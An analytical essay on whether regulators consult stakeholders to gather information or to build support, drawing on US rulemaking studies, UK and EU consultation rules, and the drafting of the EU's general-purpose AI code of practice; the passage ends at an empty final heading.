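In the United States, Feinstein (2024), in *Legitimizing Agencies*, found some evidence that public participation makes agencies seem more legitimate. Giving decisions to experts protected from political pressure had a larger positive effect than notice and comment. He found no support for the theory that control by the president helps.

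In *Valuing Administrative Democracy*, Feinstein and Walters then tested a wider range of procedures on 5,805 people. In their first experiment, participants read that the Federal Aviation Administration was considering whether to raise the retirement age for airline pilots from 65 to 75. The researchers randomly varied what participants read about the agency's procedure. Participants then answered eight questions on a scale from 1 to 7, including how fair, trustworthy and accountable the agency was. The table shows the average ratings for six of the nine versions.

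| Procedure in the text | Average rating | Gain over no participation |
|---|---|---|
| The agency decides alone | 4.42 | n/a |
| Ordinary notice and comment | 4.57 | 0.15 |
| A panel of ordinary people discusses the options and votes | 4.76 | 0.34 |
| Notice and comment, with outreach to groups that might not respond | 4.88 | 0.46 |
| Airlines, pilots, safety advocates and passengers try to agree on a proposal | 4.88 | 0.46 |
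| The same groups try to agree, then the agency takes comments | 5.05 | 0.63 |

The largest gain is about half a standard deviation. If we picked one person at random from the group with that gain and one from the group that read about no participation, the first would give the higher rating roughly 64% of the time. For ordinary notice and comment, the figure is about 53%, and the difference in ratings was not significant at the 5% level. Supporters of Donald Trump and Kamala Harris responded similarly.

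Critics of lengthy procedures argue that people care more about getting results quickly, so in a second experiment participants chose between pairs of procedures that also differed in how long they would delay the decision. They chose procedures in which stakeholders tried to agree on a draft 61.5% of the time, and procedures in which agency staff wrote it alone 40.3% of the time. Longer delays made procedures less popular. Participants chose those with a delay of four months 56.8% of the time, compared with 49.6% for 25 months and 35.3% for eight and a half years. They still preferred stakeholder talks with a delay of 51 months to staff drafting with a delay of four months.

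People probably value participation more in such an experiment than in ordinary life, because the researchers told them about the procedure and then immediately asked what they thought of the agency. Few people ordinarily know how an agency wrote a rule, and Feinstein and Walters acknowledge that the effects may not carry over into lasting public support. But they argue that people affected by a rule start to notice procedures, and that participants also read about delays, which should have drawn attention to the drawbacks of participation.

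The experiments also left out the agency's final decision. A pilot who has to retire may think less of the consultation once she knows she has lost. Feinstein and Walters cite several earlier studies in which people judged a process partly by its outcome, although other studies found that participation helped even among those who disliked the result. An American experiment by Ruder and Woods found little sign that fair procedures make food and drug rules legitimate regardless of what else happens, but it did find that openly skipping those procedures could do harm.

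If these results apply outside experiments, a standard comment period would do little to win an agency public approval. Contacting groups that rarely respond, or having opposing groups discuss the draft together, would work better. But the agency would also have to tell people it had done this, which is much easier for a rule about pilots' retirement than for one about how banks calculate their capital.

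## What regulators' consultation records show about purpose

Officials rarely write down that they held a consultation to win allies, but they do leave invitations, questions, minutes, written answers and successive drafts. These records show what a consultation could have achieved, though not what the officials privately wanted.

The American law professors Sant'Ambrogio and Staszewski (2018) suggest in *Public Engagement in Agency Rulemaking* that an agency should plan by asking why it wants to engage the public, whom it is trying to reach, what information it needs, how and when to get that information, and what to do with it. An outsider can ask most of these questions about a finished consultation and use the answers to work out why the agency held it.

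### Five indicators

| Indicator | Suggests information-gathering | Suggests coalition-building | Fits both |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the drafter asks | Before choosing an option, and again when new questions come up | When there is a text to endorse or opposition to calm | A comment period on a full draft, on the date the law sets |
| What the drafter asks | Questions whose answers could change a particular provision | Which concessions would win a group's agreement | "Do you have any comments?" |
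| Whom the drafter invites | People with relevant knowledge, even if they have no influence | People who can block or defend the rule, even if they know little about it | Large firms that have both knowledge and influence |
| What the response document answers | New facts and arguments, whoever sent them | The requests of influential groups, with credit for their help | Long, careful answers that a court or overseer will read |
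| Whether the text changes | Where the evidence was new, even if nobody pressed the point | Where an influential group objected, even without evidence | Where an influential group objected and had good evidence |

Early consultation is easy to misread, because it suggests information-gathering only if the agency was still undecided. According to *Participation in the U.S. Administrative Process*, American agencies can reduce the risk of lawsuits by negotiating a proposal in advance with the groups most likely to sue, outside the formal comment process and its record-keeping rules. These negotiations may take place as early as meetings held to gather technical information.

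When anyone can take part in a consultation, the list of participants is also weak evidence of whom the drafter wanted to hear from. For example, businesses dominated the public consultations of the EU agencies studied in Beyers and Arras's *Who feeds information to regulators*, but the agencies had not picked them. Knowing whom officials telephoned, or went back to with a second question, is more useful.

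Response documents can mislead because agencies also use them to build a reputation. Jevnaker (2018), in *Organized Interaction Between Regulators and Stakeholders*, therefore recommends checking what happens to the responses inside the agency. If the engineers drafting a rule never receive the technical comments, the agency can't be learning much from them.

An indicator is stronger evidence of purpose when it is much more common under one purpose than the other. Suppose, using invented figures, that a drafter is equally likely to want information or allies. If 80% of drafters who want information publish detailed answers, and 60% of those who want allies do too, finding detailed answers raises the chance that a drafter wanted information from 50% to only 57%. If 40% of drafters who want information seek out an expert with no political influence, compared with 10% of those who want allies,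 finding such an invitation raises the chance from 50% to 80%. One such invitation can therefore be better evidence than a thousand pages of replies. The indicators also overlap, since an official with six weeks to write a rule will probably ask late, invite the usual people and answer briefly, whatever her purpose.

The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau left an unusually clear record when it redesigned the forms that explain a mortgage to a borrower. *Democratizing Rule Development*, by Sant'Ambrogio and Staszewski, describes how the Bureau began consulting before it had a proposed rule. It posted two prototypes online, asked consumers and lenders what was missing and how easy the forms would be to use, and received more than 27,000 comments and emails. Visitors could also click on the parts they liked or disliked, and staff used the clicks to map where readers focused. Meanwhile,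 the Bureau tested the forms in five rounds of one-to-one interviews around the country and revised them after each round.

The interviews are the best evidence that the Bureau wanted information, because a few borrowers reading a form in private can show which line is confusing but can't defend an agency in Congress. The online exercise is more ambiguous, because it revealed problems with the forms but also introduced thousands of consumers to a new agency with powerful critics.

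The US Forest Service's record on its 2012 planning rule is more mixed. It held a science forum, four national roundtables, 33 regional ones and separate meetings with Native American tribes. It hired a federal institute that specialises in resolving environmental conflicts to design and run the process. The science forum suggests that the agency wanted facts, and its choice of organiser suggests that it also hoped to reduce opposition.

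### What official guidance gives as the purpose

Official statements usually include both purposes. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, says in its recommendation *Public Engagement in Rulemaking* (2018) that participation can give agencies more comprehensive information, make their decisions more legitimate and accountable, and increase public support for their rules. The recommendation drew on research by Sant'Ambrogio and Staszewski, whose reasons for participation include "improved regulations" and "public acceptance of regulation".

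ACUS's practical advice leans towards gathering information. It tells agencies to ask detailed questions, leave room for other points, and explain how the answers influenced the proposal. It also tells them to look for experts and people with relevant experience who don't usually take part. ACUS says agencies generally use requests for information when deciding whether to act, and advance notices when they have some options in mind. But it also notes that meetings can change participants' positions, and it advises agencies to consider whether a rule is likely to be controversial. An agency that only wanted to build support could follow most of this advice too.

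British guidance comes closer to ruling out consultation that is only for show. Under the UK government's 2018 consultation principles, officials should not consult for the sake of it. They should consult while a policy is still at a formative stage, and not on issues where they already have a final view. For example, an official who has settled on a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents should not ask companies how long they need.

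English courts apply similar standards, known as the Gunning criteria after a 1985 case about a London council's plans for its schools. A public body that consults must do so while its proposals are still formative, give enough reasons for people to respond intelligently, allow them enough time, and conscientiously consider their responses. The UK Supreme Court endorsed these criteria in 2014, when it ruled against another London council, Haringey. The council had asked residents about a plan to cut support for poorer households' council tax, but its consultation material implied that there was no alternative. Lord Wilson gave both kinds of reason for fair consultation in his judgment. He wrote that it leads to better decisions, because officials receive and test the relevant information, and that it spares people a sense of injustice.

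The Gunning criteria fit information-gathering better than coalition-building, because an official who has already decided cannot meet them honestly, however many people she wins over. But they are harder to enforce than they look, because a judge can check the dates and read the consultation paper but can't easily find out whether an official considered the responses before rejecting them all.

The European Commission's better regulation guidelines put more weight on reporting. According to *Better regulation*, an opinion article by Markeviciute, officials should publish a factual summary within eight weeks of a public consultation, and later explain how far they took the input into account and why they did not follow certain suggestions. For targeted consultations, such as meetings with invited firms, publishing a summary is only "good practice". The public record is therefore less complete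 for meetings whose participants the Commission chose, though those meetings would reveal more about its purpose.

### Private contacts before a proposal

Sant'Ambrogio and Staszewski surveyed 43 US federal agencies about how they engage the public, then spent a year studying 21 of them through interviews, public forums and further research. Some agencies used requests for information, listening sessions and advisory committees extensively, well before proposing a rule. But almost all of this was optional, and most agencies did it only for some rules, without a regular system.

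The researchers chose the 21 agencies partly because their survey answers were the most promising, and relied heavily on what officials told them. The study is therefore good evidence that early consultation happens, but probably makes the average agency look better than it is. It also can't show whether officials skipped early consultation on a particular rule because they already knew enough, didn't need allies, or were busy.

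Private conversations are even harder to study. The US Department of Transportation requires its officials to file a public summary of any private contact about a rule that takes place after they publish the proposal, but most earlier contacts are not publicly recorded. For *The Politics of Ex Parte Lobbying* ("ex parte" here means off the public record), Yackee's team telephoned people who had commented on the advance notices for 19 transport rules. Of the 126 who answered the question about private contact, 49 (39%) said they had also been in touch with officials privately, mostly face to face.

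She then compared each advance notice with the proposed rule, or with the agency's announcement that it was dropping the rule, to see whether the plan had moved towards more regulation or less. People who had spoken to officials privately had an estimated 82% chance of seeing the rule move in the direction they wanted, compared with 58% for those who had not. The difference remained after she adjusted for other lobbying tactics and, separately, for the rule's importance and complexity.

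The gap seemed wider for rules that agencies eventually withdrew (43% against 84%) than for those they completed (64% against 82%). Private contact may therefore be especially useful for stopping a rule, though the withdrawn-rule figures come from 41 people and seven rules.

These results are weaker evidence of influence than they appear. Everyone who commented on a rule faced the same outcome, so the effective sample size is closer to 19, the number of rules, than to the number of survey respondents. Yackee also asked whether people had communicated with officials, but not who initiated the contact. If officials tended to call people who already agreed with them, those people would be more likely to get the result they wanted even if the calls had no effect.

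Her evidence on what people brought to officials is more helpful for judging purpose. Participants with private contacts were 52% more likely than others to have shared data or scientific studies, and 62% more likely to have supplied wording for the rule. Officials who welcomed the data were presumably learning something. They could also learn from suggested wording, since a bridge engineer may know how to define a crack, but they might instead accept it to win a group's support.

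Yackee also interviewed 15 agency officials and found that they used advance notices to gather new information, float "trial balloons", and find a form of regulation that people would accept. An advance notice could therefore serve to collect technical or political information or to build a coalition. A reader would need to see the notice's questions, and what the officials did with the answers, to know which purpose it served.

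State and federal bodies made up 39% of those with private contacts, and most of them were state transport departments. Businesses made up 31%, and everyone else, including public interest groups and academics, made up another 31%. The contacts with state departments fit either purpose, since a drafter would certainly call them for facts about the roads they run and the bridges they inspect, but would also call them if looking for powerful allies.

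The Environmental Protection Agency's contacts were far more one-sided. Sant'Ambrogio and Staszewski report that, in the ninety toxic air pollution rules Wagner, Barnes and Peters examined, industry had on average at least 170 times as many informal contacts with the agency before a proposal as public interest groups did. They also cite Krawiec's study of the Volcker rule, which restricts banks' trading on their own account. Financial firms and their representatives accounted for about 93% of contacts with federal agencies on that rule.

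Part of the contrast comes from differences in counting. Yackee counted people, so a company that telephoned fifty times appears once, and she spoke only to those who had answered a public notice. The EPA also had a good reason to talk to industry, because the law bases its limits for existing plants partly on what the cleanest 12% already achieve, and the companies had the figures. But industry had more than ten times as many contacts as state regulators, who inspect the same plants and have less reason to exaggerate costs. An agency that only wanted accurate figures should have contacted the state regulators more often, unless they had little data to offer.

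### Elliott's claim that notice and comment is for show

If the important conversations happen before a proposal, the public comment period may be mostly ceremony. Elliott (1992), in *Re-Inventing Rulemaking*, made the best-known version of this argument soon after serving as the EPA's general counsel. He claimed that no administrator in Washington uses full notice and comment when she genuinely wants people's input. He compared the procedure to Kabuki, a highly stylised Japanese theatre, because it formally acts out what really happens elsewhere. Murphy quotes the legal scholar Richard Stewart, who had already written in 1975 that informal consultation often largely settles a regulation's content in advance, and that organised interests may dominate that consultation.

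Officials have reasons to resist late changes. Before publishing an economically significant proposal, an agency must analyse its costs and benefits and get White House approval, and a large change may mean repeating some of this work. The duty to answer comments also encourages officials to finish their analysis early and then defend it.

For many rules, the comment period can't have gathered much information or built much support. In the 2018 fiscal year, nearly a third of proposed US rules received no comments, and more than 45% received between one and ten. Ten comments could still be valuable if one contained a decisive test result, but they would hardly persuade Congress that a rule had broad support.

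Comment periods sometimes produce new facts when agencies do far more than publish a notice, so Elliott's claim is too strong. During the Obama administration, Cornell University ran a website called Regulation Room with two federal agencies. Staff and students explained proposed rules in plain language, sought out people who rarely comment, and moderated the discussion. The agencies found it helpful to hear about practical problems from truck drivers, small haulage companies and travellers with disabilities, though much of this account comes from the project's own team.

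Agencies also change rules after comments. Wagner, Barnes and Peters found that 83% of the significant changes to the EPA's toxic air rules weakened them, usually by removing a requirement. Either new information or the threat of lawsuits could explain this, as with Yackee and Yackee's findings on business influence. To tell which, a researcher would have to check each change against the evidence in the comments and see whether equally good evidence for a stricter rule also led to changes.

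If Elliott is right that agencies do most of their learning and bargaining before they publish a proposal, the comment file will understate both. An agency whose comment period changed nothing may look uninterested in outside views, even if it had already spent two years talking to engineers or to the companies most likely to sue.

### How EU agencies choose a form of consultation

EU agencies can involve stakeholders by holding a public consultation, setting up a standing stakeholder body, or including them on the management board that oversees the agency's work. *Stakeholders wanted! Why and how European Union agencies involve non-state stakeholders* (Arras and Braun, 2017) compares the use of these methods across every EU agency and sets out two explanations for why stakeholders are involved. Agencies may involve them to get the information, organisational capacity or good reputation they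 need. Alternatively, legislators may want stakeholders involved as a way to control the agency.

This comparison is useful, but it doesn't separate information-gathering from coalition-building. Arras and Braun's first explanation groups an agency's need for information with its need for a reputation, as things the agency wants for itself. An agency that sets up a stakeholder body to learn about aircraft engines would support that explanation, and so would one that sets up a body to impress the Commission.

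The three forms differ in how well they suit each purpose. A public consultation can reach people the agency has never heard of, which is useful if it doesn't know who has the answer. But Jevnaker suggests that agencies might also use open consultations as a general way to gain legitimacy, because they can point to them as proof of openness. Stakeholder bodies admit only a limited group, whose members can explain a problem over several meetings and may also come to feel responsible for the result.

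Board seats are the least useful form of consultation for gathering facts about a particular rule. A trade union representative may know a lot about working conditions, but the board will mostly discuss budgets, appointments and work programmes. A seat gives her union influence over the agency and a reason to defend it. It also lets her monitor the agency, which is why legislators might insist on such seats.

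The form of consultation an agency chooses is stronger evidence of its purpose when the law left it a choice and it had to give something up to make that choice. An agency that needs an answer about engine wear probably wants information if it pays three retired mechanics to attend a workshop, and probably wants goodwill if it sets up a large body of industry leaders who meet twice a year.

### Missing feedback and skipped consultations

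The steps that drafters leave out of a consultation can also indicate its purpose. According to the OECD's regulatory policy outlook for 2025, 82% of member countries require officials to consult systematically when making regulations, but only 33% give participants direct feedback. A government that consulted mainly to win support should want to thank participants and tell them what it had changed, whereas one that only wanted facts could stop after reading the responses. The lack of feedback therefore suggests that many governments are not trying very hard to build support through consultation. They may be gathering information, or only complying with a legal duty.

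If consultation is for gathering information, skipping it is harder to explain, unless the drafter already knows what it needs or has asked in some other way. Under the Commission's guidelines, officials can request an exemption because of an emergency, a deadline, security concerns or "a political imperative to move ahead quickly". Markeviciute argues that almost any initiative could meet the last condition. Her organisation, the Consumer Choice Center Europe, has asked the Commission to disclose how many exemptions officials have requested since 2021.

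In November 2025 the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against EU institutions, found maladministration in how the Commission had prepared several proposals it considered urgent, on companies' sustainability duties, farm policy and migrant smuggling. The Ombudsman accepted that the Commission must sometimes act quickly, but criticised how it had departed from its own rules on preparing legislation. Campaign groups had complained that the Commission consulted mainly industry, instead of the wider public, on the sustainability proposal.

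The Commission could have learned what the existing duties cost by meeting only with industry, but it was much less likely to learn what they achieved. Workers and communities near a supplier's factory would know more about that, and a drafter who wanted to know both would have met them too, even in a hurried week. The pattern fits a Commission that had already decided to reduce burdens and wanted details, or support, from those who would benefit. It could also reflect a shortage of time, because companies with offices in Brussels can attend a meeting at short notice.

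The Commission has since begun to revise its better regulation rules, partly to adopt decisions faster. Its consultation on the revision closed on 4 February 2026 with 286 responses, and a large majority asked it not to weaken consultation or impact assessment. People who answer consultations are likely to value them, so the responses would be more useful if they showed which steps had produced information that changed a proposal and which had only caused delay.

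Markeviciute also accuses the Commission of asking one-sided questions. In its consultation on the Digital Fairness Act, a planned consumer law for online services, people who wanted new rules had many questions and answer options, while opponents had few ways to explain their views. A drafter might write such a questionnaire to build a case for a law, or to work out the details after earlier studies had settled the need for one. Markeviciute anticipates the second explanation as a defence and replies that the earlier consultations often had the same fault. She also wants the Commission to publish how many respondents support, oppose or have no view on each proposal, which would provide more political information but no technical information.

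In the United States, the exception that lets agencies skip public comment for good cause has become more important since 2025. *The Good Cause Exemption from APA Rulemaking Requirements* (1984) explains that the drafters of the Administrative Procedure Act wanted the public to participate both so that decisions would be well informed and so that participants would be satisfied with how government works. But they also knew that participation takes time, and that a full comment period on a minor, uncontroversial change would be wasteful.

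In April 2025 President Trump directed agencies to repeal regulations they considered plainly unlawful under recent Supreme Court decisions, and to skip notice and comment where the good cause exception allowed it. The reasoning was that comments are unnecessary if the law requires the repeal. Earlier that year, the Department of Health and Human Services had ended a policy, in place since 1971, of taking comments on rules about grants, benefits and contracts, which the Administrative Procedure Act exempts from notice and comment. The department argued that the extra procedure was costly and reduced its flexibility.

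Comments about a rule's costs can't save it if it is clearly unlawful. But commenters might show that the rule is lawful after all, or that the agency should phase it out slowly because, for example, hospitals have signed ten-year contracts that depend on it. An agency that skips consultation is assuming it has nothing important left to learn. It also needs outside allies less than usual, because the president, its most powerful overseer, has already told it to act.

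An agency that invokes good cause can still consult people in other ways. *Good Cause for Goodness' Sake* recommends methods that take fewer resources than notice and comment and make better use of current technology. These methods offer a fairly simple test of whether the agency wants information. If it does, it should at least call the hospitals before it repeals the rule.

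## The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI

The EU's AI Act, which came into force on 1 August 2024, puts duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots and many other products. Every provider must document its models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce systemic risks, such as somebody using a model to help build a biological weapon.

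The Act states these duties in general terms. The code of practice, which the European Commission published on 10 July 2025, describes steps a provider can take to meet them. The code is meant to help companies comply while outside bodies develop technical standards (Torchio and Goodger, 2025, *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*).

The people drafting the code had reasons to want both information and support. AI companies knew a great deal about how to test their own models, and they would also decide whether to sign the code.

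### What the law says about drafting and signing

Article 56 of the Act deals with codes of practice. Recital 116, in the Act's preamble, explains the aim and gives different groups different roles in drawing up a code. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI, could invite all providers to participate. It should collaborate with national authorities, and could "consult with" civil society organisations, experts and other stakeholders where appropriate.

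The recital gives two reasons for involving outsiders and does not mention winning signatures. The first is that codes should reflect the state of the art, which is a matter of technical information. The second is that they should take account of diverse perspectives, which could mean facts or interests.

Signing the code mainly benefits a company by changing how the Commission supervises it. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, signatories can rely on the code to demonstrate compliance, and the Commission will focus on checking that they follow it. A company that doesn't sign has to report what it does instead and explain why that is enough, for instance by comparing its measures with the code's. It may also get more requests for information and for access to its models.

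A company can sign some chapters and not others, but it loses the benefit for the chapters it leaves out. It can also withdraw at any time. The AI Office will review the code at least every two years, and signatories can decide whether to sign each new version. The Commission therefore has to keep companies willing to sign long after the first text is final.

Signatures were more valuable to the Commission because the duties applied from 2 August 2025 but the AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Losing signatories matters less to a drafter if regulators will enforce a decent standard on them anyway, as in the earlier example of five firms and a code of varying stringency. In the code's first year, a company that refused to sign had the same legal duties as everyone else but faced no fines from the AI Office.

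### From the first call to the final text

On 30 July 2024 the AI Office opened a public consultation on general-purpose AI and, separately, invited organisations and experts to help draw up the code. The European Commission's call was open to model providers, downstream providers (companies that build products on other companies' models), industry groups, civil society, rightsholders, academics and other independent experts. They had until 25 August to apply, less than four weeks in the middle of the summer holidays.

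The consultation received almost 430 submissions. Nearly 1,000 people attended the opening online plenary on 30 September, according to the European Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024). At that meeting, the AI Office presented its first results from the submissions.

The participants came from all the groups in the call, and the Commission mentions a high number of professional organisations, but the total doesn't show how many came from each group. A plenary of 1,000 could include 600 companies and 50 civil society organisations, or 50 companies and 600 rightsholders. Researchers could count each type of participant in the EU agencies' consultations, but they can't do this from the headline figures for the code.

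The AI Office divided the participants into four working groups, which covered transparency and copyright, how to assess systemic risks, how to reduce those risks by technical means, and how companies should govern them. It appointed 13 independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs, who led the discussions and wrote the text. One of them was Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who helped develop modern AI.

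| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 30 July 2024 | Consultation and call for participants open |
| 30 September 2024 | Opening plenary |
| 23 October 2024 | First workshop for model providers |
| 14 November 2024 | First draft |
| 19 December 2024 | Second draft, with an online survey for participants |
| January 2025 | Working groups meet, then providers, then a plenary |
| 11 March 2025 | Third draft |
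| Late March 2025 | Working groups meet, then providers, then a plenary |
| 10 July 2025 | Final text |

Participants could comment at the meetings or in writing within two weeks. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a March 2025 description of the process, calls it "inclusive and transparent". The process was large. If each of 1,000 participants had sent two pages on a draft, the 13 chairs would have had 2,000 pages to read, or about 150 each. Spoken comments were even more limited. If participants had been spread evenly across the four groups, a two-hour meeting would have given each person less than 30 seconds.

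The chairs also had to keep the Commission, the member states and Parliament informed. The AI Board, where the member states are represented, heard about progress on 10 December 2024, and the European Parliament invited the AI Office and the chairs the next day. The AI Office and the AI Board gave advice but would also later decide whether the code was adequate, so a chair who wanted the text to survive had to take them into account too.

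The AI Office first expected to finish the code in April 2025, then in May. It published the code in July, only 23 days before the duties began to apply, and asked existing providers to sign before 1 August.

The delay may have given the chairs time to deal with difficult comments. But the timetable published in March listed no working-group meetings after the third draft's round, only a closing plenary. Nearly four months passed between that round and the final text, and outsiders can trace changes made in this period less easily than changes between the published drafts.

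### The providers' separate workshops

Providers attended the working groups like everyone else, but they also had their own workshops with the chairs. The AI Office had scheduled four sets of these workshops by the end of March 2025. Leaving aside the plenaries, a provider could therefore speak at seven rounds of meetings, compared with three for a consumer group.

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two campaign groups that monitor lobbying, objected to this kind of privileged access. According to Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants*, their report argued that large technology companies had "structural advantages" from early in the process and lobbied the Commission to weaken the code.

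The Commission explained that providers were the code's "main addressees" and that the workshops would help inform each round of drafting. It also said that the AI Office was ensuring transparency about the discussions.

The two parts of this explanation imply different purposes. Being a main addressee is a reason to seek a company's agreement, because the company will have to follow the text whether or not it knows anything useful. Informing the drafting is a reason to seek its knowledge, and this is a stronger reason for separate meetings. An engineer may be able to explain to a small group why a test gives misleading results, but would struggle to do so in 30 seconds at a meeting of 250 people. She may also be unwilling to describe her company's security weaknesses in front of its critics.

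However, the need for detail and confidentiality also applies to independent laboratories that test models. They have technical knowledge too, and less reason than providers to exaggerate what testing costs. A drafter who wanted only information would give them about as much time as providers and let them examine the providers' claims.

In both January and March, the working groups met a week before the providers. This order let the chairs ask providers whether other participants' suggestions would work in practice, but it also let providers respond to those suggestions without the people who had made them present.

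Separate workshops added to an advantage that the largest companies already had, since they could afford more staff to follow the drafting. Equal speaking time would not have removed that advantage. More meetings don't prove more influence, however, because the chairs might have listened to seven rounds of complaints and changed nothing.

In June 2025, the same two campaign groups also said that consultancies the Commission had hired to support the drafting had conflicts of interest. Kroet (2025), in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*, reported that the groups were taking a complaint to the European Ombudsman. Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025) adds that, according to LobbyControl, they had first raised their concerns with the Commission, which had failed to respond.

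The outcome of the complaint is unclear. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, later described three ongoing inquiries into AI in the EU administration, according to The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role*. None is about the consultants, but her office could have closed that case by then or decided not to open an inquiry.

The complaint matters because consultants can affect a text without writing it. If they summarise hundreds of comments for the chairs, they decide which points are prominent and which are merely grouped under "other concerns". An adviser whose other clients include AI companies might do this fairly, but participants would have less reason to trust the summary.

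### Risks to fundamental rights

One of the most disputed changes between drafts was to the list of risks a company has to assess. The first draft included large-scale discrimination among the systemic risks. In the third draft, the chairs limited the compulsory list to four risks: cyberattacks, chemical, biological and similar weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. They moved discrimination and other risks to fundamental rights to a second list, which companies could consider.

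The final text partly reversed the change. When looking for systemic risks, a signatory must consider risks to fundamental rights, but it decides for itself whether any of these is systemic for its model. It must always assess the other four risks.

There is a serious legal argument for the change. The Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models. A simple program can discriminate against job applicants just as an advanced one can, so discrimination may not be specific to advanced models. But the same definition also mentions negative effects on fundamental rights. Both sides could therefore cite the definition, and the chairs had to decide how much weight to give each part.

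New evidence is a less likely explanation. In only eight months, the chairs moved these risks from compulsory to optional, and then to something in between. That looks more like a continuing disagreement about the law, or about how much to ask of companies, than a response to new findings, such as a study showing that more capable models discriminate less or that existing laws on equal treatment already dealt with the problem.

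Companies also had an interest in a shorter list of compulsory risks, because each one requires tests, staff and paperwork. The chairs knew that signing was voluntary, so this interest could influence them without any open threat. If they shortened the list to get every company to sign, they didn't fully succeed, because Meta refused the final code. But they may have kept another company from leaving, which can't be determined from the list of signatories.

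The order of the changes is some evidence against a simple bargain with industry. If companies had made a short list a condition of signing, the chairs would have had little reason to partly restore fundamental rights in the final text. Still, the compromise may have made little difference to companies, because they could still decide that a particular risk was not systemic.

A narrower code doesn't necessarily mean a narrower legal duty. When enforcement began in August 2026, the Commission included threats to fundamental rights among the large-scale harms that providers of the most advanced models must address, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). A company that dismissed these risks after brief consideration might therefore still have to explain why.

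### External assessment

The chairs also tightened the rules on testing by outsiders. The first draft asked companies to let independent experts assess their models, but left largely open when they had to do so. The third draft required an independent assessment before a company put one of the most advanced models on the market, unless the model could count as sufficiently safe.

The final text still requires a company to use independent evaluators unless its model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process, or the company has looked for qualified evaluators and failed to find any.

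Whether the code needs an exception for a shortage of evaluators depends on how many qualified teams exist, which the chairs could have learned through consultation. Suppose ten companies each release four advanced models a year, and a good evaluation takes one team six weeks. The 40 evaluations would take 240 weeks of work, enough to keep five teams busy all year. If only three qualified teams existed, a rule without the exception would delay models solely because of the shortage, but if there were eight, the exception would be unnecessary and companies might abuse it.

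Providers could tell the chairs how many models they planned to release, though they might not want competitors to know. Evaluators could say how many models they could test, but they also benefit from a rule that creates demand for their services. The chairs would have benefited from asking both groups and comparing their answers.

The exception for similarly safe models also has a practical justification, since a company that makes a small improvement to a model may learn little from repeating every test. But the company is the first to decide what counts as similar. Providers that want to avoid pointless work and providers that dislike outside scrutiny would both ask for this exception.

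Legal argument could also have played a part. The Act requires companies to evaluate their most advanced models, but its preamble describes independent external testing as only one way to do this. A company could reasonably object that compulsory external testing went beyond the law, while a supporter of such testing could reply that companies can't be trusted to evaluate their own models.

The published drafts fit all three explanations, though evidence is a more plausible explanation here than it was for fundamental rights. The best way to tell would be to find out who first proposed each exception and what they sent with it. A count of available testing teams would suggest that the chairs had learned something. A letter saying that several companies could not sign without the exception would suggest that the chairs had made a concession, though the same submission might also include such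 a count.

The Commission has since treated external testing as important. In November 2026, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told journalists that providers of very capable models must have outside experts test them (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). She called this a duty under the Act and did not mention the code's exceptions. If the Commission takes that view in practice, the code will have shaped what the Commission expects even from companies that never signed it.

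### Who signed and who refused

Kroet (2025) reported on 1 August 2025 that 26 companies were among the first to sign the code, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, IBM, OpenAI and the European developers Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha. By September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies that had signed in full, including Anthropic.

Companies have been both added to and removed from the lists, so the drop from 26 to 21 doesn't mean that exactly five left. At least one early signatory, Accexible, was on the European Commission's list in April 2026 but had been removed by September. It may have withdrawn, closed, or stopped being a provider.

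xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the safety and security chapter, as Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) reported. It has to show in some other way that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright. Meta refused the whole code. It said that the code restricted innovation and that Europe was heading down the wrong path on AI. TechInformed reported that xAI accused the rest of the code of "overreach", and that no Chinese companies were on the first list. The September 2026 list did not include well-known Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba either.

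These refusals are weak evidence about whether the code is too strict. Meta might have objected to a duty that the drafters had misunderstood, or to one they had understood and wanted to keep. xAI's choice is more informative because the company distinguished between chapters and was willing to sign the one with the heaviest duties on advanced models. But it might have expected the AI Office to demand much the same safety measures anyway, in which case signing that chapter added little to its obligations.

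The number of signatures is not a very useful measure either. The safety chapter is relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models, though others may choose to follow it. The code loses much less if a start-up with one small model leaves than if Google does. Meta's refusal is therefore a bigger failure than the five-company difference between the two lists.

A signature also does not show that a company thinks the code is good. The company may have signed because the text suited its operations, because the chairs had weakened a rule it disliked, or because it wanted fewer requests for information. Virkkunen emphasised the first of these reasons when the Commission published the code. "Co-designed by AI stakeholders, the code is aligned with their needs," she said before inviting all providers to sign, according to AI, Data & Analytics Network's *EU publishes General-Purpose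 AI Code of Practice*.

Virkkunen presented stakeholders' involvement as a reason to sign the code, not as a reason to think that the rules would prevent accidents. This is the clearest public sign that the Commission used the consultation to build support. But she spoke after the drafting had finished, and an official can advertise a consultation as a joint effort even if everyone in it was trying to learn how models work.

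Some outsiders worry that reaching agreement required too many concessions. In February 2026 the European Ombudsman opened an inquiry after a member of the European Parliament complained about energy reporting. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies*, the Act requires providers to keep up-to-date information on the energy used to develop a model, while the code allegedly exempts them in some circumstances. The Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation* reports that she asked the Commission to explain the possible discrepancy.

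The complaint raises the question of whether a voluntary code can excuse companies from a legal requirement, which is separate from whether the code should be stricter. The code can reasonably leave out measures that the law doesn't require, but it can't safely exempt companies from those the law does require, because a company that relied on it would think it was complying when it wasn't. The chairs might have added the exemption because some developers cannot measure their energy use. That would be useful information, but it would be a reason to change the Act or help companies estimate the figure.

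### How the Commission has used the code

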